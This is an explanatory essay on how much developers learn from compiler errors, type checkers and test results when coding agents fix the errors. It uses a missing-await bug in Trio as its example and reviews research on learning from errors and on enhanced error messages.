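# What developers learn from compiler errors, type checkers and tests when AI writes the code

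## Who receives the error message when an agent writes the code

A machine verifier is a program that checks code and reports the faults it finds. Compilers, type checkers and test suites are the common kinds, and some specialised work also uses proof checkers. Their output (an error message, a type error, a failing test or a pass) is verifier feedback. For most of the history of programming, that feedback went to the person who had just written the code, who read it, worked out what was wrong, changed the code and ran the check again, often many times a day.

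AI tools have changed this loop to different degrees. An autocomplete assistant, such as early GitHub Copilot, suggests the next lines inside the editor. A chat assistant answers questions and writes code on request, but the person still runs the code. A coding agent repeatedly edits files, runs the verifiers, reads their feedback and repairs the code. *The Work Behind Delegation* (Park, Arvi and colleagues, 2026) describes developers who give agents such as Claude Code and Codex a high-level direction and leave them to carry it out. Such a developer may see only a finished change and a passing test run.

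Verifier feedback may still build human skill when an agent receives it, if people read along or ask for explanations. It may also teach them nothing, or teach them something other than programming, such as how to word a request so that the agent makes fewer mistakes. Whether people learn from the feedback matters to more people than the programmer, because someone (the overseer) has to judge whether AI-written code is correct and safe to use.

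### One missing word

A small bug makes the question concrete. Trio is a Python library for programs that do several things at once, such as downloading many web pages in parallel. It relies on "async" functions, which can pause while other work goes on. To call one, the programmer writes the keyword `await` in front of the call. Here the programmer has forgotten it:

```python
async def nap(seconds: float) -> None:
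    trio.sleep(seconds)   # should be: await trio.sleep(seconds)
    print("Rested")
```

The function prints "Rested" without sleeping. Python treats an awaited call as two operations. `trio.sleep(seconds)` creates a "coroutine" object, a sleep that has not yet started, and `await` runs it. Without `await`, Python creates the object and throws it away. Trio's *Tutorial* calls this "an incredibly common mistake" and gives a longer example, in which the function times its own sleep and prints 0.00 seconds.

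One might expect Python to stop with an error, as it does when a call lacks a required argument. Instead the interpreter, the program that runs Python code, prints a warning and carries on:

`RuntimeWarning: coroutine 'sleep' was never awaited`

The timing of that line is unreliable because it depends on when Python clears discarded objects from memory. Under PyPy, an alternative implementation of Python, it may not appear until well after the mistake. The wording is also awkward for beginners. Trio's tutorial was meant to teach the library without the word "coroutine", but it includes an apology for the word because Python's warning uses it. Python's documentation shows the same warning for asyncio, the standard library's counterpart to Trio, whose debug mode also shows where the program created the coroutine.

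The warning is accurate, but to understand it a reader has to know, or find out, that calling an async function does not run it. Finding that out is part of diagnosis, which means working out why code fails, as distinct from seeing that it fails or making the failure go away. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), which reports a randomised experiment with Trio and a chat assistant, counts this warning among the errors that force a programmer to understand how the library works. Trio's tutorial even advises readers who have not yet made the mistake that triggers the warning to make it on purpose.

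### What each verifier checks

A compiler translates source code into a form that a machine can run, and it rejects code that breaks the rules of the language. Python does a light version of this before running a program. An `await` inside a non-async function is a syntax error, and nothing runs. Leaving `await` out of `nap` breaks no grammar rule, so the code passes this check. Rust's much stricter compiler flags the equivalent mistake earlier. In the example in The Rust Book's *Futures and the Async Syntax*, it warns that futures (Rust's counterpart to coroutines) "do nothing unless you `.await` or poll them", but the program still compiles and then does nothing when run. A project can raise that warning to an error, as one of the Rust compiler's own test files does. Even then, a clean compile shows only that the code obeys the language's rules, and the program may still do the wrong thing.

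A type checker checks, without running the code, whether each value is the kind that the surrounding code expects, such as a number, a piece of text or a coroutine. mypy, which Python programmers often use, reports an `unused-coroutine` error for `nap`. mypy's *Error codes enabled by default* explains that ignoring what an async function returns is usually a mistake, because the function's body won't run. mypy's *Error on unused awaitable expressions*, the change that extended this check to other awaitable objects, attaches a hint to add the `await`. So the programmer gets the line, the kind of fault and a likely remedy before the program has run.

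All of this depends on the annotations `: float` and `-> None` in the first line of `nap`. By default, mypy skips functions without annotations, as its *Getting started* explains. The version of the bug in Trio's tutorial has none, so mypy would report nothing wrong with it. A programmer can also remove the error without making the function sleep. Writing `_ = trio.sleep(seconds)` does this because the code now technically uses the result. So does adding a `# type: ignore` comment, which mypy's *Common issues and solutions* suggests for spurious errors. And if the programmer had remembered `await` but asked for a sleep a hundred times too long, mypy would report no error, because the wrong duration would still have the right type.

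A test suite runs the code on chosen inputs and compares what happens with what should happen. In a classroom the same machinery often takes the form of an autograder, a system that runs tests on students' code and returns a score or a list of failures. pytest-trio's *Quickstart* includes a test that sleeps for one second and then checks that at least a second has gone by. Adapted to `nap`, it looks like this:

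```python
async def test_nap():
    begun = trio.current_time()
    await nap(1)
    assert trio.current_time() - begun >= 1
```

With the bug in place, this test fails. The test runner, pytest, prints the `assert` line and labels it an AssertionError. The failed assertion shows that too little time passed but doesn't mention `await`. The interpreter's warning appears separately, in a summary further down. The same bug has produced a type error that nearly gives the answer, a warning that names an unfamiliar object, and a test failure that shows only the symptom. How much diagnosis is left for a human depends a good deal on which of these appears first.

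Tests can also miss bugs that their writers didn't think to check for. The test above would pass if the sleep took ten seconds instead of one. pytest-trio offers a simulated clock that allows an exact comparison, but someone has to think of using it. A weaker test that calls `nap(1)` and checks only that it finishes would pass with the bug still there. The run would then end with a line like "1 passed, 1 warning", because a warning does not fail a test unless the project's settings make it do so, as pytest's *How to capture warnings* shows. Worse, without a plugin for async code, versions of pytest before 4.4.0 listed async tests as passing when they had not properly run them.

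A proof checker gives the strongest kind of pass. The author writes a precise mathematical statement and a proof of it, and the checker accepts the proof only if every step follows. The statement might be, for instance, that a function returns a correctly sorted list for every possible input. In Lean, a widely used proof checker, two blue check marks in the editor's margin signal acceptance. The check catches unfinished proofs and the placeholder `sorry`, which stands in for a missing proof. But according to the Lean reference manual, the check is meaningful only if the formal statement corresponds to what its author meant. If someone described `nap` in Lean and proved that it always finishes, the theorem would also be true of the version that never sleeps.

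### The same bug in four arrangements

In the oldest arrangement, the person who writes the code also repairs it. She runs `nap`, sees "Rested" appear too soon, reads the warning, perhaps looks up "coroutine", and adds the missing `await`. She can learn how async calls work this way, but she doesn't have to. She might add `await` simply because the warning contains the word "awaited", or she might let the editor add it. JetBrains' *Missing `await` syntax in coroutine calls* documents a check in PyCharm and related editors that flags the call and offers a quick-fix to insert the keyword. Developers could therefore repair errors without diagnosing them before AI agents existed. An autocomplete assistant mostly preserves this arrangement, but it may suggest the line with `await` already in it, which leaves no error to learn from.

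With a chat assistant, the developer still runs the code and sees the warning, but she pastes it into the chat window. The assistant diagnoses the problem and replies with a corrected line, probably with some explanation. Whether she learns anything from the diagnosis depends on what she asks and reads. Copying the fix and moving on is delegation, which means handing over a task without working out the solution oneself. If she instead asks why the original line did nothing, she may end up understanding coroutines better than she would have alone.

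She asks a coding agent for a function that waits a given number of seconds, then watches the agent work. The agent writes `nap`, runs a test, gets the failure and the warning, inserts `await` and runs the test again. Everything the first programmer saw also appears on her screen for a few seconds, among a lot of other output, but she may not read it. Park and colleagues observed 19 experienced developers working with their usual agents and found that they distinguished monitoring, in which they read the agent's reasoning and followed the commands it ran, from plain waiting. "I do something else—other work, or I just watch YouTube," one of them said. Some switched between the two during a single run.

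Finally, the person may see only the result. She opens the finished change and finds a correct `await trio.sleep(seconds)` and a passing test run, with no sign that the line was ever written differently. The warning is in the agent's log, but she has no reason to look for it. She can still read the code, run it and ask questions about it, but she no longer has the moment when something she believed about the program turns out to be false. A pass is also only as informative as the tests behind it, which the agent may have written too. If the agent had left out `await` and written the weak test, the run would still have passed, and the only defence would have been a reviewer who could spot the missing word.

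### From feedback to memory

The four arrangements differ in how far the feedback gets. To learn from an error message, a developer has to receive it, read it and remember the lesson. Someone also has to diagnose the fault, and the developer presumably learns more by doing this herself or at least following the diagnosis. Each step can fail separately. A warning can appear on a screen that nobody is watching. A developer can read "never awaited" and paste it elsewhere without wondering what it means. She can also diagnose the fault herself and be puzzled by the same warning a month later.

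Less contact with errors may not mean less learning. People also learn from correct examples, and a programmer who reads `await trio.sleep(seconds)` in a hundred finished changes may learn to include `await` without ever having left it out. A clear explanation from an assistant might teach as much as twenty minutes of searching. Experiments are needed to determine how much each of these contributes to learning and whether one can replace another.

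The lesson from an error can also end up in a project file instead of a developer's memory. Park and colleagues built their account on an older framework by Thomas Sheridan, who studied people supervising autopilots and industrial robots. Sheridan's cycle ends with a stage called Learn, in which the supervisor reflects on what happened and plans better next time. In the developers' workflows this became "Update Assets", an optional stage in which they record lessons in project files that guide the agent in later tasks. After the Trio bug, for example, a developer might add a line requiring `await` on every call to an async function, and the next agent would probably avoid the mistake. The developer who wrote the line presumably understood it, but a colleague who joins the project later can benefit from it without needing to understand it. Both may be getting better at planning and instructing,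 which is a real skill but a different one from knowing why the line is needed.

### What counts as having learned

A working `nap` function shows that the task is finished, but it is poor evidence that anyone learned anything, since the person in the first arrangement and the person in the last can hand in identical code. Shen and Tamkin hypothesise that generating code with AI is a shortcut to the finished task that skips most of the learning.

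Learning can mean code comprehension or skill formation. Code comprehension is knowing what a particular piece of code contains and how it behaves. Skill formation is gaining a lasting ability that the person can use later without the AI. A careful reviewer can know exactly what `nap` does and still miss a forgotten `await` in the next file, while an expert in Trio may never have opened this project. An overseer needs both, and a study that measures one provides only indirect evidence about the other.

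Shen and Tamkin divide skill into four abilities, taken from earlier work on how computing courses assess students. In the running example, debugging means finding out why `nap` returns at once, and code reading means predicting from the text what the function will do. Code writing means producing a correct version, and conceptual knowledge means being able to explain why calling an async function does not run it. They left code writing out of their quiz, reasoning that a web search or an AI query easily corrects syntax errors. But syntax errors can be hard to tell from conceptual ones, since the missing `await` looks like a typo but often reflects a gap in understanding.

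Studies that compare groups on such abilities often report an effect size, usually Cohen's *d*, which is the difference between the two group averages divided by the spread (the standard deviation) of the scores:

*d* = (average of group A − average of group B) / standard deviation

If one group averages 68 points on a quiz, the other averages 60, and the standard deviation is 16, then *d* is 0.5. By convention, about 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. With bell-shaped scores, a *d* of 0.5 means that roughly 69 per cent of the better group score above the other group's average. Dividing the gap by the spread lets readers compare a 27-point quiz with a 100-point exam, but the same gap in points gives a larger *d* when the participants are very alike. *d* also doesn't measure how certain a result is. A value of 0.5 could easily be luck with twenty people, but almost certainly isn't with two thousand.

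## What theories of learning predict when someone else fixes the error

Psychologists and education researchers have spent decades studying how errors and help affect learning, mostly with word lists, school mathematics and office software. Their theories predict different things about what a programmer misses when an agent adds the forgotten `await` for her. According to some, people learn by producing answers and making mistakes, so she misses the most useful part. Others predict that a beginner learns more from studying a good solution than from searching for one, so she may lose nothing and could even learn more.

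### Errors as teachers

People remember an answer better if they produce it than if they only read it, which psychologists call the generation effect. Slamecka and Graf (1978), in *The Generation Effect*, gave University of Toronto students cards with pairs of words. On some cards the students read both words aloud, such as "rapid" and "fast". On others they saw "rapid" and the letter "f" and had to supply a synonym. Either way they said each word aloud once, so extra repetition could not explain a difference in memory. In all five experiments, each with 12 or 24 students, people remembered the generated words better. The gap was sometimes modest. In the last experiment, which used rhymes, students recalled 68 per cent of the words they generated and 61 per cent of those they read. It made no difference whether they expected a memory test, which matters here because programmers at work don't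 expect one.

In four of the five experiments, the same students generated some words and read others. Hirshman and Bjork (1988) found evidence that this design exaggerates the effect, for instance because people may pay more attention to the words they generate. In later experiments, people who generated a word learned less about how it related to the other words. A developer who adds `await` herself might likewise remember the keyword without connecting it to coroutines. *A Generation Advantage for Multiplication Skill and Nonword Vocabulary Acquisition* reports the effect for arithmetic too. But Slamecka and Graf's students only had to retrieve a word they already knew, "fast", and someone who has never heard of a coroutine has no explanation to retrieve.

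Metcalfe and colleagues (2024) note that in most experiments, people's own errors help them remember the correct answer, provided they then receive it. A mypy hint to add `await` gives the developer the correct answer, but a failed assertion doesn't.

Productive failure applies a similar idea to whole concepts. A teacher gives students a problem they don't yet know how to solve, lets them try and fail, and then teaches the solution by building on their attempts. In an early experiment, which had no lesson at the end, eleventh-grade science students worked in groups on Newtonian mechanics problems. Some groups had loosely defined problems and others had well-defined ones. The groups with loosely defined problems struggled and produced poor solutions, but their members later did better than the other students when working alone, both on problems like those they had practised and on less familiar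 ones.

Across 53 later studies, students who tried problems before being taught did better on average on tests of concepts and transfer to new problems than students who were taught first. The average advantage was 0.36 (Hedges' *g*, a version of Cohen's *d* corrected for small samples). The difference was close to zero on carrying out procedures. The advantage was larger when the lesson built on students' own attempts, but children in the second to fifth grades did slightly better when taught first. The exact size of the average advantage is doubtful. Correcting for missing studies raised it to 0.87, although this correction normally lowers an average because researchers tend to publish successes. About three quarters of the comparisons came from mathematics and physics.

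Error management training comes closer to a programmer's work. Trainees get some basic information about a piece of software, then difficult tasks with no instructions for solving them. The trainer encourages them with slogans such as "The more errors you make, the more you learn!" Keith and Frese (2008), in *Effectiveness of Error Management Training*, pooled 24 studies with 2,183 participants. In 21 of the studies, people learned to use new software or to search electronic databases. The comparison groups either followed step-by-step instructions or explored without the encouragement. Error management training came out ahead by 0.44 on average, but the advantage varied a good deal with the test:

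| When and how researchers tested people | Advantage of error management training (*d*) |
|---|---|
| During training | No reliable difference |
| After training, all tasks | 0.56 |
| On tasks similar to the training | 0.20 |
| On tasks that needed a new solution | 0.80 |

If this pattern holds for programming, a manager who watches only how smoothly the work goes will not notice what programmers fail to learn. The loss would appear later, when they face an unfamiliar bug.

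The encouragement accounts for only part of the benefit. People who explored with it had an advantage of 0.19 over people who explored without it, and a larger advantage over people who followed instructions, so much of the benefit seems to come from working things out. Heimbeck, Frese and colleagues tested this directly in *Integrating Errors into the Training Process*, with 87 people learning a computer program. Those who explored with encouragement did better than either comparison group.

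People may also learn from errors only when the feedback is clear. The advantage was 0.56 where trainees could easily see the consequences of their actions, while tasks with unclear feedback showed no reliable benefit. The difference between the two sets of studies narrowly missed statistical significance, but it fits one of the worst individual results, in which people learning to search a database did much better with step-by-step guidance (by about 0.75). A poor search returns a list of records just as a good one does, and a novice may not be able to tell them apart. By this standard, mypy's type error is good training material, much better than Python's late warning.

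### Watching a repair as a lesson

A worked example shows a problem with its step-by-step solution. The usual argument for using them comes from John Sweller's cognitive load theory, which starts from the fact that people can hold only a few things in mind at once. A beginner searching for a solution uses most of that capacity on the search and has little left for noticing how the solution works. A newcomer to Trio might check whether `nap` expects milliseconds, reinstall the library and rewrite the `print` line before thinking about `await`. She might spend twenty minutes on this and learn very little about coroutines. *Exploring the Assistance Dilemma* (2014), which compares several kinds of instructional material, cites reviews of many experiments in which worked examples helped, particularly among novices.

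Michelene Chi and colleagues reported in 1989 that the students who learned most from worked physics problems were those who explained to themselves why each step followed. Alexander Renkl later found that many learners read examples passively or superficially. These findings suggest that a developer who watches an agent insert `await` learns little unless she asks herself why the line needed it.

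The examples can also contain mistakes. In *Delayed Learning Effects with Erroneous Examples*, McLaren, Adams and Mayer (2015) gave middle-school pupils incorrect solutions to decimal problems and had them find and fix the errors. The study repeated an earlier experiment with 390 pupils instead of 208, and the benefit of the erroneous examples appeared on a delayed test. *More confusion and frustration, better learning* analysed computer logs from this line of research and found that pupils given erroneous examples were more confused and frustrated than pupils who solved problems. Despite the paper's title, the more confused and frustrated pupils scored lower on the tests. Struggle may accompany learning without causing it, so making programmers' work harder would not in itself make them better programmers.

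Adults can learn from other people's errors too. Keith and Frese describe an experiment in which firefighters studied accounts of real incidents. One group read accounts in which the commander made mistakes, such as underestimating the resources needed, while another read success stories. The firefighters who had read about mistakes later identified more problems in new scenarios. This is probably the closest of these experiments to watching an agent, because the firefighters neither made nor repaired the errors. But the researchers chose the mistakes and discussed them with the firefighters, whereas an agent's log contains whatever went wrong, mixed with a lot of routine output.

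Showing someone the whole solution can also fail badly. VanLehn and colleagues (2007) recount a 1975 study by Wood and Middleton of adults teaching young children to assemble a puzzle. The children learned most from tutors who gave just enough information for the next move. Three tutors mostly put the whole puzzle together and then asked the child to do the same, which Wood and Middleton called "disastrous". An agent that finds and repairs a fault in a few seconds similarly gives the developer the whole solution, but it doesn't ask them to try afterwards.

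### Feedback that makes people worse

Even correct feedback does not reliably help. Kluger and DeNisi (1996), in *The Effects of Feedback Interventions on Performance*, pooled 607 effect sizes and found an average improvement of 0.41, but more than a third of the interventions made performance worse. Neither chance nor the difference between praise and criticism explained the harm. They explain the variation by where feedback directs attention. They expect the largest gains when the task is familiar and the feedback draws attention to the gap between the result and the goal, and smaller gains, or losses, when it draws attention to the person. By this account, a failing test that points to the missing second of sleep should help more than a long list of failures that mostly makes a beginner feel stupid. A passing test reveals no gap, so it gives the developer little reason to look closer.

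Kluger and DeNisi wrote in 1998 that their explanation covers mostly motivation and leaves learning processes aside. That limits what we can conclude about learning from this evidence, since a person can perform better with feedback without learning anything that lasts.

Salmoni, Schmidt and Walter proposed the guidance hypothesis in 1984 after reviewing research on how people learn movements, such as moving a lever to a target. According to the hypothesis, feedback after every attempt guides learners towards the right movement, but they may come to rely on it instead of learning to judge their own attempts. They then do well in practice and badly once the feedback stops. Keith and Frese describe an experiment by Shea and Morgan that found a similar reversal without changing the feedback. People who practised three movements one at a time did better during practice than people who practised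 them in random order, but worse on a later test.

A programmer who leaves every repair to an agent could do good work for years and still be unable to find a bug without it. Relying on the agent is reasonable for routine work if she will always have it, but her own judgement is needed most when the agent and its tests have both missed something. The hypothesis also applies to ordinary verifiers, so someone who has always relied on mypy to catch a missing `await` may never have learned to spot one.

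### How much help to give

Education researchers call the question of how much help to give learners, and when, the assistance dilemma. Hardly anyone recommends giving no help or doing all the work for the learner. Help saves time and prevents floundering, but it can remove the thinking that produces learning. *Assistance dilemma*, a page from the research centre LearnLab, argues that neither side in the dispute between direct instruction and discovery will simply turn out to be right. The best level of help depends on the purpose of the lesson and what the student already knows, and it has to be found by measurement.

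How much a learner benefits from help depends on what she already knows. A worked example shows a beginner steps that she could not have found herself. An expert already knows the steps, so reading them takes time and adds little, while solving the problem gives her useful practice. Researchers have often found that help which benefits novices does nothing for experts or even slows them down, a pattern known as the expertise reversal effect. However, *Exploring the Assistance Dilemma* found that students with more and less prior knowledge did not benefit differently from the materials it compared, although the materials differed in how much time and mental effort they took.

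A programmer's prior knowledge also has to be judged separately for each bug. A developer with fifteen years of Python may be a novice with Trio. She can read a traceback and narrow down a fault, so she can attempt a diagnosis that a first-year student could not, but she may not know what a coroutine is. A short explanation of coroutines might help her more than a finished repair or an hour spent trying to work out the warning alone.

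Some results favour this kind of middle course. In three studies with a computer tutor, students who both studied examples and solved tutored problems learned more efficiently than students who only solved problems. Mathan and Koedinger argue that a tutor should let learners make the errors a reasonable novice would make, then guide them through detecting and correcting them. Most coding agents are not designed for this and give every user as much help as it takes to finish the task.

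### What each theory predicts for the missing `await`

None of these theories was written with coding agents in mind, so the predictions in the table are inferences from them. The table covers the four arrangements in the running example: the developer diagnoses the error, passes it to an assistant, watches an agent repair it, or sees only the passing result.

| Theory | Diagnoses it herself | Passes it on | Watches the repair | Sees only a pass |
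|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generation effect | Remembers the fix best | Remembers her question better than the answer | Remembers the fix less well | May remember the finished line |
| Productive failure | Learns the concept if a good explanation follows | Learns if she tries to diagnose it first | Learns little unless she has already tried | Learns nothing from the failure |
| Error management training | Gains most, especially for unfamiliar bugs | Loses most of the exploration | May gain if she studies the agent's mistake | Has no error to learn from |
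| Worked examples and self-explanation | A novice flounders, an expert gets useful practice | A novice gains if she works through the explanation | A novice gains if the steps are clear and she explains them | Has a solution without the steps |
| Kluger and DeNisi's account of feedback | Does better if the message points to the fault | Does better if the reply draws her attention to the fault | Does better if she notices the gap between result and goal | Sees no gap |
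| Guidance hypothesis | Learns to judge her own code if she checks it before the verifier does | Does well now, worse without the assistant | Does well now, worse without the agent | Does well now, worse without the agent |

The theories come closest to agreeing in the last column, where a developer who sees only a passing result learns little or nothing from the error, although she may learn something from reading the finished code. They also more or less agree that an expert gains from diagnosing a fault herself.

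The theories disagree about novices. Cognitive load theory predicts that a novice will learn more by studying the repair than by looking for it. Research on productive failure and error management training suggests that she should try first, even if she fails. Part of this conflict comes from differences in how people were taught and tested. In productive failure, a teacher explains the solution afterwards, whereas a programmer alone with a warning may never get a good explanation. Trying first also helped with concepts and unfamiliar problems but made no difference to procedures. A novice who studies the repair might therefore learn to write `await` just as well, but be worse at recognising the same misunderstanding in another library.

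But some of the conflict is real, and an experiment could address it. One group of newcomers to async code would spend ten minutes trying to diagnose `nap` and then read an explanation. Another would spend the whole session on the explanation and further examples. A week later, both groups would look for a different async bug without AI. If the first group did better, trying to diagnose a bug first would be worth the time even for people who mostly fail. If the second group did better, beginners could learn more from an agent that explained its repairs well than from the error message.

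### From the laboratory to the agent

The studies behind these theories took place in conditions very different from work with coding agents. Most participants knew they were there to learn, and their materials were designed to teach them. A developer at work usually wants to finish the feature. Nobody tells her that errors are welcome, and no teacher turns her failed attempts into a lesson. Productive failure and error management training could therefore have smaller benefits at work, even for developers who write all their own code. The generation effect seems to depend less on an intention to learn, because it appeared in students who didn't expect a test. But those students were in a laboratory, attending to one card at a time.

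Most of the experiments also lasted only hours or days, so they can't show what happens to a programmer over five years. Slamecka and Graf's fourth experiment gives a small hint. Students went through the same words five times, and they kept remembering the words they generated better than the words they read, but the gap shrank in the last two rounds. Repeatedly reading correct code might similarly make up for some of what a developer misses by not writing it. But the comparison is loose, because the students had to recall the words after every round, and a developer who approves finished changes doesn't have to recall the code.

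Agents also change how many problems a developer meets. Slamecka and Graf gave students in both conditions the same number of words and usually the same four seconds for each. A developer with an agent might see twenty repairs in the time that one diagnosis used to take. If she learned a tenth as much from each repair as from a diagnosis, she would still learn more overall. But she may learn nothing from the repairs, and the older experiments can't rule this out because they measured how much people learned under fixed conditions.

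A programmer whose own code fails because she forgot an `await` has a reason to correct what she believed about async calls. If an agent forgets it, the failure may have no bearing on what she believes. She could regain some of the benefit of making the mistake herself by guessing the cause before she reads the agent's explanation, since a wrong guess would expose her own misunderstanding. Guessing takes perhaps half a minute, but she has to notice the failure before the agent fixes it.

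## What programmers learn from compilers, type checkers and tests when they write the code themselves

When an agent handles a developer's error messages, she loses some learning only if she used to learn from them. For decades, researchers have studied how programmers use error messages, mostly with students who wrote or repaired the code themselves. They know a fair amount about whether programmers read the messages and how quickly they fix the fault, but much less about whether anyone is a better programmer a month later, because studies have rarely checked.

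### What people do with a compiler error

Some researchers suspected that students skipped many error messages, and Barik, Smith and colleagues tested this with an eye tracker in *Do Developers Read Compiler Error Messages?* (2017). They recruited 56 students from software engineering courses, who had an average of 1.4 years of professional experience. Each student got ten faulty versions of a Java library and had five minutes to repair each one. The faults produced the kinds of compiler error that had taken up the most developer time at Google. The students could not search the web, and nobody told them whether their repairs were correct.

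The students did read the error messages. Depending on the task, 13 to 25 per cent of their fixations (moments when the eyes rest on one spot) landed on them, a large share for a line or two of text. An average fixation lasted 419 milliseconds on a message and 394 on source code, compared with 275 for people silently reading English in earlier research. Longer fixations usually mean harder text, so compiler errors seem to be about as hard to read as the code they describe.

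Students who returned to an error message more often were less likely to fix the fault. But the number of revisits predicted success only weakly (an R² of 0.16, where 1 is perfect prediction), and the correlation doesn't show that the message caused the failure. A student who is stuck for another reason will also look at the message again, because she has few other clues.

Most students got two of the ten tasks wrong. In one, the library contained a method called `sublist` that should have been called `subList`. The line above it was `@Override`, which in Java declares that a method replaces one from a parent class. No parent class had a method called `sublist`, so the compiler reported that the method "must override or implement a supertype method". Of 55 students, 47 got rid of the error without correcting the spelling, either by deleting `@Override` or by adding an empty `sublist` to the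 parent class. Two students found the misspelling, and the other six ran out of time. In the second task, a method was missing from a parent class, but the compiler named two child classes that now lacked it. Of 54 students, 49 added the method to both child classes and one put it back in the parent.

Wrong repairs took about 20 seconds longer than correct ones on average, so these students were not simply rushing. Their code compiled but failed the library's own tests, which the researchers used for marking. A programmer who writes `_ = trio.sleep(seconds)` to get rid of mypy's error does much the same thing. Some students may even have learned the wrong lesson, because the error went away when they deleted `@Override` and nothing else suggested that the name was the problem.

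### Rewriting the messages

Researchers who tested whether rewriting error messages to make them clearer helps programmers got conflicting results. *Compiler Error Messages Considered Unhelpful* (2021), on the website It Will Never Work in Theory, lists ten recommendations from a review of the research, such as showing examples of similar errors and reporting errors at the right time.

Denny, Luxton-Reilly and Carpenter (2014) randomly assigned 83 students in a two-week summer course to see either ordinary Java error messages or enhanced ones, which included an example of the mistake and how to correct it. The enhanced messages made no significant difference to how many submissions failed to compile, how many failed in a row or how many attempts students needed to fix common errors.

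Becker got the opposite result in *An Effective Approach to Enhancing Compiler Error Messages* (2016), using an editor called Decaf that displayed explanations of 30 kinds of error next to the original Java messages. The study compared two successive year groups of beginners in Dublin, each with just over 100 students, over four weeks. Students without the explanations made an average of 265 errors each, and students with them made 188. Repeated errors, where a student gets the same error on the same line in two consecutive compiles, fell from 13,849 to 9,752.

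Repeated errors fell mostly because errors fell overall. Among the 15 most common messages, repeats made up about 56 per cent of errors without explanations and 57 per cent with them, so the explanations don't seem to have made students more likely to fix an error at the next attempt. The students who saw explanations may have made fewer errors because they had learned to avoid them, which would be real skill formation, or because they were a slightly stronger class. One error that Decaf didn't explain ("illegal start of type") was also noticeably rarer in their group. A stronger class would produce that pattern, although Becker suggests that help with one error might also help students with others.

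For *Do Enhanced Compiler Error Messages Help Students?*, Pettit, Homer and Gee (2017) added explanations of compiler errors to Athene, the autograder for a C++ course at Abilene Christian University. They compared four semesters before the change with four after it, a total of 36,050 submissions. Students repeated an error on their next submission 13.71 per cent of the time after an ordinary compiler message and 13.99 per cent of the time after one with an explanation.

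Those averages mix different years. In the four later semesters alone, students repeated about 14 per cent of the errors that came with an explanation and 19 per cent of those that didn't. But Pettit and colleagues wrote explanations for the most common errors, which may also be the easiest to fix, so the gap is weak evidence that the explanations helped.

Athene's records are also incomplete, because most students compiled their programs on their own computers before submitting them. Of the 28 students who answered a survey, 17 said they had submitted a program at least once just to see the explanation. Popular explanations could therefore have increased the number of recorded errors. Students liked the explanations, and 21 of the 28 believed that they helped prevent the same mistakes in other programs, but the share of submissions with compiler errors showed no sign of this.

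Prather, Pettit and colleagues (2017), in *On Novices' Interaction with Compiler Error Messages*, considered whether the explanations were fine but students were too overloaded during an assignment to use them. They first used two small pilot studies to redesign the messages. Students had avoided the "Need More Help?" button that opened each explanation because using it felt like cheating or giving up, so they relabeled it "More Information".

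They then gave a class six short quizzes. Each quiz showed faulty code and its compiler message, and asked where the error was, what it was and how to fix it. Every student saw the ordinary message alone in three quizzes and the explanation as well in the other three. The 27 students who took all six got 14 of 81 answers wrong (17.28 per cent) with ordinary messages and 5 of 81 wrong (6.17 per cent) with explanations. The difference is only nine answers, but this is the most direct evidence here that a clearer message improves understanding.

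The benefit was harder to see when students wrote their own program. In a separate session, 31 students had 35 minutes to write a small program while thinking aloud. They averaged 67 per cent, compared with 84 to 90 per cent in earlier semesters, at least partly because they couldn't look at their old programs. Students who finished opened 23 of the 31 explanations they were offered, while those who didn't finish opened 9 of 29. One student got the same message ten times, ignored the explanation nine times, then read it and fixed the error. Reading the explanations may have helped students finish, but the students who were most lost may also have stopped reading them.

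*Targeted Example Generation for Compilation Errors* (Ahmed, Sindhgatta and colleagues, 2019) describes TEGCER, a tool that gives students examples instead of explanations. It matches a faulty line of C with similar mistakes by earlier students and shows how those students repaired them. In seven weeks of lab classes at IIT Kanpur, an Indian university, 238 students with TEGCER took 78 seconds on average to get their code compiling again. The previous semester's 453 students, who had only the compiler's messages and human tutors, took 103 seconds. The tool did badly when the compiler pointed to the wrong line. Students with a stray closing brace took 84 seconds with TEGCER and 46 without it.

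Ahmed and colleagues chose examples over finished repairs because they worried that students would copy a repair without understanding it. But students can also copy the pattern of an example without understanding it, and researchers couldn't tell from repair times whether they had.

### Messages from a language model

Handwritten explanations tend to cover only common errors because someone has to write each one. A language model can write one for any error, using the student's own code. Taylor, Renzella and colleagues (2023), in *dcc --help*, added model-written explanations to a C compiler for beginners, and 2,565 students used the feature more than 64,000 times in ten weeks. Reviewers judged a sample of 400 explanations and found that 90 per cent of those for compile-time errors and 75 per cent of those for run-time errors were conceptually accurate. The model often included corrected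 code, although it was instructed not to, so a student who asked for an explanation might get a repair as well.

In an experiment with 106 students, Santos and Becker (2024) compared GPT-4's explanations with the compiler's own messages and with handwritten explanations. GPT-4's explanations led to faster fixes than the compiler's messages on only one of six faulty programs, and the handwritten explanations did best. Wang, Mitchell and Piech got much better results with GPT messages in *A Large Scale RCT on Effective Error Messages in CS1*, a randomised trial with 8,762 students in a free online course. Students who saw messages from a GPT model repeated an error on the next attempt 23.1 per cent less often than students who saw standard messages, and needed 34.8 per cent fewer additional attempts to fix it.

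Both results could be right, because one trial counted attempts and the other measured time. A long explanation may save a student a failed attempt but take just as long to read. The students in the online course were also working on their own programs, whereas Santos and Becker's students repaired programs they were given. A trial with thousands of students can also detect differences that a trial with 106 would miss.

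| Study | Comparison | Result for the new messages | What it measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denny and colleagues | Random assignment | No significant difference | Failed compilations and attempts per error |
| Becker | Successive year groups | Fewer errors | Errors while students used the tool |
| Pettit and colleagues | Before and after | No clear difference | Repeats on the next submission |
| Prather and colleagues (quizzes) | Same students, both kinds of message | Fewer wrong answers | Understanding of the error on the page |
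| Ahmed and colleagues | Successive semesters | Faster | Time to repair |
| Santos and Becker | Experiment with prepared programs | GPT-4 faster on one task of six | Time to repair |
| Wang and colleagues | Random assignment | Fewer repeats and attempts | Next attempts at the same error |

In every row, researchers measured the result while students still had the new messages, so none of these results shows what the students could do once the messages were gone. *Measuring the Effectiveness of Error Messages Designed for Novice Programmers* (Marceau, Fisler and Krishnamurthi, 2011) used a finer measure, the edit a student makes in response to a message. A student who changes the right part of the program has probably understood something, even if the code still doesn't compile. This gets closer to measuring diagnosis than counting attempts does, but it covers only the minute or so after the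 message.

### Type checkers

Much of the research on types is about whether they make programmers faster or their code less buggy, with little about what people learn from type errors.

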